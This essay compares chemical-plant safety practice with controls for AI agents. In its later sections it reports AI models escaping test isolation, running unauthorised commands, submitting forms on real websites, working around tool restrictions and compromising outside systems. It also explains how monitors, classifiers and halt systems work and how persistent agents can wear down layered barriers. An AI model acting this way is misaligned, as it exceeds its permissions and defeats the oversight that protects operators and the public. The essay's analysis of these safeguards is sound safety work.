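Introducing a system in stages also helps. Control Engineering's *Promoting Excellence in Process Automation*, which the vendor Yokogawa hosts, describes software for automating procedures on distillation columns. Engineers first ran it offline alongside the real operation and adjusted it to match what the best operators did, which increased the operators' understanding and trust. The software wasn't neural, but the approach resembles the six months of advisory operation at Yokkaichi. That period didn't entirely remove the operators' nervousness.

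Forbes and colleagues, two of whom worked for Saudi Aramco, report that the company's plants make clearly better use of MPC where operators receive basic training and communicate well with engineers. They give no figures, and well-run plants may simply be better at training, communication and control.

A staged introduction builds operators' trust in the controller, but it does not preserve their manual skill, which fades over the years as they get less practice. Training simulators can replace some of the lost practice, and Kano and Ogawa say that the process industry uses them widely for start-ups, shutdowns and abnormal situations. A plant could also schedule manual shifts. One shift in 20 would give up about 5% of the controller's benefit, which may be reasonable if an operator is the only fallback.

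### What would a clean accident record show?

Turner and Guiver had a strong commercial reason to cite an accident caused by a rival's neural network, but they cited none. The lack of accidents in suppliers' own success stories is even weaker evidence that none happened, since a vendor is unlikely to advertise an accident and a plant owner may have legal reasons to keep quiet. Only a systematic search of accident investigations could establish whether a neural controller was identified as a cause in any of them, and even finding none would be hard to interpret.

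Investigators may not record what kind of software was running, which makes it difficult to tell whether a learned system contributed to an accident. Kano and Ogawa cite HSE's investigation of the explosion and fires at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994, which injured 26 people and caused about £48 million of damage. HSE criticised the excessive number of alarms, their poor prioritisation and displays that didn't help operators understand what was happening. If a neural soft sensor contributed to a similar accident, investigators might well describe it as an instrument or as part of the control system.

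The small number of neural controllers is another difficulty. Suppose 100 of them run for ten years without an accident. By the same calculation as for a clean test record, those 1,000 controller-years rule out only accident rates above about one in 330 years per controller. If investigators would name the network in only one in ten such accidents, the record rules out only rates above one in 33 years.

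The other safeguards make it even harder to judge a controller by its accident record. In the methanol column example, the alarm, the safety system and the relief valve all fail together once in 100,000 demands. Suppose the 100 controllers were so bad that each drove its column towards overpressure ten times a year. Over ten years they would make 10,000 demands on the safeguards and cause 0.1 accidents on average, so the chance of having no accident would still be about 90%.

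A clean record would therefore be evidence mainly about the safeguards. It would make a long series of disasters unlikely, but it would not show whether the controller was good or bad. Counts of operator takeovers, blocked outputs and interlock trips would show much more about the controller, but plants seldom publish them.

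## Do these lessons carry over to AI agents?

An AI agent is usually a large language model connected to tools. Given a request, the model takes a step, such as running a program or opening a web page, and uses the result to choose the next one, until the task is finished or someone stops it. Suppliers of plant equipment use the word "agent" more loosely. The "AI agents" at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, for example, are decision rules, more like a PID loop than a chatbot, that turn readings into control moves.

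### Agents in control rooms

ControlRooms, a Texas software company, launched four agents for chemical and energy plants in September 2026, according to its press release, which Chemical Online reproduced as *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. One agent searches thousands of readings for unusual combinations and reports them before the ordinary alarms sound. Another suggests remedies, using the plant's engineering documents and operating procedures. The other two record what operators say or type and draft a summary for the next shift.

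These agents read live data and documents, and they write advice and records. The release doesn't mention them sending commands to the control system. It doesn't name a language model either, though the agents summarise shifts and interpret voice notes, which are typical jobs for one. ControlRooms says it is live at more than 30 plants, but that count probably includes plants using its earlier software, since the release announces the agents' launch.

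An agent's advice can be harder to check than a soft sensor's estimate. If a soft sensor estimates that the methanol contains 0.8% water, a laboratory test will eventually show whether that is right. But an agent might advise less reflux because a tray is probably fouled, and the operator may have no measurement that can confirm or rule this out before acting.

Honeywell's Experion Cognition appears to go further. Honeywell (2026) introduced it in June as a platform within its DCS network that makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and acts on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. Honeywell demonstrated a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, and planned to start selling the product in the third quarter of 2026. In several pilots, the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm. That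 could double the time an operator has to react, but Honeywell gives no figures for false or missed warnings.

"Automated decisions" could mean changing a setpoint or only choosing which message to display. The announcement doesn't specify which variables the agents may change, whether an operator has to approve each change, or whether the AI includes a language model. So neither product is evidence that a language model acts on a running plant without approval. But two products are a small sample, and a plant could use a language model this way without publicising it.

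Borouge International's chief operating officer calls the project the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations. The learned rule at Yokkaichi had already been running a column in a petrochemical plant for four years, so this claim, like Yokogawa's, depends on how its terms are defined.

The choice of supplier also matters. *Honeywell awarded four contracts worth $40m by Borouge* (Digital Refining, 2013) reports that Honeywell won the job of supplying the control system, safety system and APC for an earlier project at Ruwais. If the unit in the 2026 trial has similar equipment, one company supplies the agent, the controls and the shutdown system. The safety analysis should then check that shared software, network links or maintenance accounts don't give the agent a path to the shutdown logic.

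### How an agent differs from a plant controller

If a network may set the methanol column's steam anywhere from 4 to 6 tonnes an hour, in steps of 0.1, it has 21 possible outputs. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.) An agent that types a 20-character command using the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard has 95<sup>20</sup> possible outputs, or about 4 × 10<sup>39</sup>.

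Nearly all of those commands are gibberish, so the count exaggerates the problem. The bigger difficulty is that commands don't lie on a scale. If engineers run the column at 4 tonnes and at 6, they have good reason to expect that 5 is also tolerable. Testing two commands gives no such assurance about a third, because a command that deletes a folder may differ by a few characters from one that lists its contents.

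The effects of an agent's actions are also harder to predict. Engineers can write down the mass and energy balances that govern a column. When an agent submits a form on a website, the result depends on software the agent's owner has never seen and on whoever reads the form.

The rule at Yokkaichi outputs only two valve positions, so it cannot rewrite an interlock, but an agent that can write code and use accounts may be able to change the software that is supposed to restrain it.

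This last difference undermines the multiplication that engineers use for protection layers. Suppose three independent barriers each miss one bad action in a hundred. A random fault gets through only if all three miss it at once:

$$0.01\times0.01\times0.01=0.000001$$

Now suppose an agent tries again after each refusal and keeps whatever ground it has gained. It needs 100 attempts per barrier on average, so it gets past all three after about

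$$\frac{1}{0.01}+\frac{1}{0.01}+\frac{1}{0.01}=300$$

attempts. The barriers are exactly as good as before, but the figure of one in a million assumed that nothing was searching for gaps. If the first refusal ends the task, the chance of getting through returns to one in a million per task. For an agent, what happens after a barrier works can therefore matter as much as how often it works.

Persistence of this kind has already caused trouble. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described a model that kept probing its surroundings after it hit restrictions, whereas earlier systems had tended to stop, according to IT Brief New Zealand. OpenAI said the same persistence had made the model good at long tasks, including research mathematics.

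### Recent incidents

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had, without authorisation, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on one of their own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in incidents it had reported in July and September.

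*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the hazard instead of adding another barrier, much as a chemical plant can store less of a toxic material.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the July incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. People were relying on a barrier that wasn't there, as happens in a plant when someone bypasses an interlock for maintenance and forgets to restore it. Plants look for such faults by testing their safety systems periodically, and this practice is just as useful for agents.

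OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models got around their isolation during security evaluations. They compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of another company, Hugging Face, "despite existing controls". OpenAI had reduced some safeguards for these evaluations to measure what the models could do.

### Limits on actions

Six practices account for much of the safety of learned controllers in plants, and each has a rough equivalent for agents.

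| Practice | Why it works in a plant | Nearest counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limited outputs | Engineers can test the extremes | Permissions, narrow tools and isolated environments |
| A stop that doesn't depend on the model | It has its own sensor, logic and valve | A system that refuses to run the model |
| A working fallback | Conventional loops or an operator can run the unit | Reversible steps, backups and people who can do the task |
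| Staged autonomy | Errors appear while someone can still reject them | A limited release under close monitoring |
| Frozen weights | Test results continue to describe the controller in service | A fixed model with fixed instructions, tools and stored notes |
| Simpler methods first | A simpler controller has fewer ways to fail | An ordinary program, or a person |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* for limits outside the model ("Super Intelligence" is his term for today's AI systems). He wants companies to separate the model from the software that organises its work and from the set of actions available to it. He traces the idea to a rule security engineers have followed since the 1970s, that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. A steam limit in the DCS meets that standard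 because the network cannot change it.

An agent can be constrained just as tightly if its tools are narrow enough. Suppose an agent on the methanol column can affect the process only by requesting a steam setpoint, and the DCS accepts only values from 4 to 6 tonnes an hour. That limit applies whether the number comes from a PID loop, a small network or a language model. This no longer works once the agent can run arbitrary code, because that single permission lets it do most of what the computer can do.

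Limits on single actions also miss harm that builds up, like the furnace tube that ages too fast without ever reaching its alarm temperature. OpenAI found this with models that work for hours or days. Many safeguards approve or block one action at a time, which is no longer enough to track where a long series is heading. An agent allowed to issue refunds of up to $50 without approval could pay out $20,000 in 400 refunds. A daily cap solves that case because refunds can be added up, as engineers can add up the tube life used. Small disclosures of confidential information can't be added up this way, so a person or a system has to judge the whole sequence.

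The closest equivalent to an interlock is a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, or for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks that action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is the valuable part because it prevents the 300 attempts in the example above. An interlock compares one pressure with one limit, a comparison engineers can test completely, but a classifier is itself a learned system with errors that nobody can list in advance.

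### Stopping an agent

OpenAI has built something close to a plant's emergency shutdown. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job running a model on the company's research computers and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's system stops a job. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model at work. If they find a problem, they raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the computers that run the model check the job's authorisation and refuse. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because those computers keep a temporary copy of earlier authorisations. OpenAI is trying to shorten the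 delay.

None of this requires the model's cooperation, which is also the main advantage of a safety instrumented system. Many shutdown valves have a spring that closes them if they lose power or air, and Control Room similarly refuses all requests if it fails or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. It is harder to guard against a halt system that keeps running with wrong information, and a watchdog signal has the same weakness.

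Detection is the weaker half of the arrangement. The column's shutdown measures the hazard, pressure, directly. A monitor has to infer from an agent's text and actions whether it is doing something it shouldn't, and people may then have to decide what the alert means. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set the expectation that teams pause an activity if they cannot clear a flag within 30 minutes. An agent that acts every five seconds can take 7 more steps in 35 seconds, but 360 in 30 minutes. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, lists among OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures an alert that failed to bring the expected stop.

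The halt system is one layer among several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different protections for research, staff use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, adds that training runs without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. That trigger is much more like a pressure switch, because it responds to a definite event and does not require judging what the model intended.

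### What takes over?

After a shutdown, the methanol column's steam is off, and an operator can restart it by following a written procedure. An agent's work often has no equivalent state. Suppose an agent is paying 500 invoices and plans to record them all as paid at the end. If someone stops it after 300, none will be recorded as paid, and a colleague who restarts the job will pay those 300 invoices again.

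Software engineers know how to prevent this. The agent could record each payment as it makes it, or work through a database that either completes every change in a group or cancels them all. In both cases, someone has designed a safe state into the task. An email or a submitted form is harder to recall, so requiring approval beforehand is better protection for those steps.

Stopping can also do harm in a plant, as the fired heater showed. But engineers can design one shutdown sequence for a heater and use it for decades, while a general agent may start a different kind of task every hour. Refusing a request also stops only the model, and programs the agent has already started on other computers could keep running. A complete stop would have to find and end those programs too.

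Agents in control rooms have a better fallback, at least at first. ControlRooms says its system augments the plant's alarm thresholds, so a plant that switches it off still has its alarms, loops and procedures. The danger comes later, from changes in staffing. Honeywell says its agents help less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's, and can widen each operator's responsibilities. That appeals to a company whose senior staff are retiring, but it also means that when the agent is out of service, someone with less experience has more equipment to look after. To be able to run without the agent, a plant has to keep enough skilled people, which cancels some of the saving.

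### Staged autonomy

At Yokkaichi, operators spent six months approving the learned rule's moves before it controlled the valves. A similar precaution worked for the persistent model that OpenAI described, because the failures appeared during a limited, monitored release to staff. OpenAI halted access, built new tests from those failures, retrained the model to behave better over long tasks and rebuilt parts of its monitoring. It then restored access with restrictions.

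The first stage is harder to copy at an agent's pace. An operator at Yokkaichi had about 15 minutes to consider each recommendation. A person who had to approve an action every five seconds would face 720 decisions an hour and soon approve them without reading. Asking for approval only before consequential steps is more realistic, but someone has to define in advance which steps are consequential.

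A clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability for an agent than for a column. The column does the same job every day, and even so, 35 days without a failure rule out only frequent failures under similar conditions. An agent's next task may be unlike any it has done before. Records also don't transfer well between versions. Years of experience with models that stopped when they met a restriction would have given little reason to expect one that kept trying to get past it.

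A plant controller can distinguish a test from real operation only through its readings, whereas a language model may form a view about which it is in. When Anthropic studied its earlier security incidents, it altered the transcript of one to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Anthropic reported that the model still took harmful actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. One transcript doesn't establish a general pattern, but it does show why testers have to ask how a language model interpreted the test, which they never have to ask about a steam controller.

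### Frozen weights

The rule at Yokkaichi doesn't seem to learn while it runs, so the plant's tests apply to the controller in service. An agent's behaviour can change even if its weights don't, because it also depends on the agent's instructions, its tools, the documents it reads and the notes it has kept from earlier tasks.

ControlRooms advertises this as a benefit, and says every alert, voice note and resolution makes its agents "smarter". The company doesn't say whether this changes the weights or only the stored information, but either can create a second feedback loop like the one Siemens had in its steel mills. Suppose an operator notes that a high reading on tray 12 came from a bad thermometer. The agent stores the note and, three months later, attributes a real rise in temperature to the same thermometer. The operator accepts the explanation and records it, which gives the agent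 a second, false example of the thermometer failing.

A plant can limit the problem by treating the agent's notes and instructions as part of the controller. Staff would keep dated versions, review additions and retest the agent after a significant change, preferably on a library of past upsets. Nadella similarly proposes that companies continuously test the whole system, including its changes. He also wants failure reports to include the implementation details that alter an agent's behaviour while it runs. The reason for freezing a controller applies fully to agents, but plants are unlikely to freeze everything, because an agent that remembers nothing from one shift to the next would be much less useful.

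### Is an agent needed at all?

ENEOS Materials used reinforcement learning for two valves that conventional automation had failed to control, and kept PID and APC elsewhere. Suppliers still recommend this arrangement. Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026) reports that panellists at a June trade show, all from companies that sell digital products to plants, agreed that AI would not replace control systems or physical models. They also described North American companies as cautious about AI, partly because earlier digital projects had fallen short of expectations.

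The same test is easy to apply to agents. If the job is to copy each laboratory result into the plant's database, an ordinary program does it the same way every time, and engineers can check the program once. An agent is worth considering when the inputs are too varied for fixed rules, such as ten years of handwritten shift notes. The comparison should include the computing and staff time needed for supervision. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, not counting the people who respond to alerts.

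If companies follow this advice and give the predictable work to ordinary programs, the agents are left with open-ended tasks, for which it is hardest to write limits, define a safe state or collect a meaningful record. This problem was much milder in plants. The column at Yokkaichi was hard to control, but it had the familiar dangers of a distillation column.

### Are layers and limits enough?

Nadella treats the problem as one of engineering and asks how a company can use a model it doesn't fully trust. He deliberately sets aside alignment, or how to give a model the right aims. Companies already limit the risk from employees with access to important systems, since any of them might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. They verify identity, restrict privileges, log activity and contain the damage. He would add that an authorised person must always be able to stop a model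 mid-task, and that no model should be the only check on its own work. His company sells AI systems to businesses that need this reassurance, but the argument can be judged separately.

Nadella's proposal goes further than process safety usually does. Engineers doing a protection layer analysis assume that equipment fails by accident, whereas Nadella assumes that the model may be compromised. That makes his proposal closer to the security assessment that IEC 61511 requires than to a calculation that multiplies failure rates. He also concedes that using models to monitor other models can leave a company with what he calls "nested black boxes".

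Anthropic's review of its own evaluations gives this view some support. In evaluations run inside its standard isolation software, the company found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources it wasn't supposed to. It did find mistakes people had made in configuring the isolation, and models had used them, without compromising any outside system. This suggests that better installation and regular testing would prevent a good share of the trouble, although the company searched with automated monitors, which could have missed something.

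OpenAI's experience suggests otherwise. One of its models found a flaw in its isolation after about an hour of trying, on a task where earlier models had given up. The barrier's good record was therefore due as much to the earlier models giving up as to the barrier's strength. The evaluations in which agents reached Hugging Face didn't fairly test a full set of safeguards, because OpenAI had reduced some of them, but the remaining controls were meant to contain the agents and failed. OpenAI has added more barriers while also working on alignment.

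OpenAI has compared itself with other safety-critical industries, though its examples are aviation and nuclear power, not chemicals. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning for the most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that it can match those industries' rigour soon, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

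The strongest reason for doubting that the plant's method of multiplying failure rates carries over to AI agents is that a more capable model can make every barrier more likely to fail. Suppose three barriers each fail once in 1,000 attempts against today's model and once in 10 against its successor. The chance that all three fail, found by multiplying the rates, rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand, a millionfold increase with no change to the barriers themselves. A relief valve on the methanol column lifts at 2.2 bar whether a PID loop or the most capable model has set the steam. An agent confined to a plant's ordinary control system, without the accounts or connections to alter the shutdown logic, is still backed by that valve and the separate safety system. An agent whose tools and restraints are all software has no barrier of that kind, so its owner has to measure the barriers'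 failure rates again with each new model.
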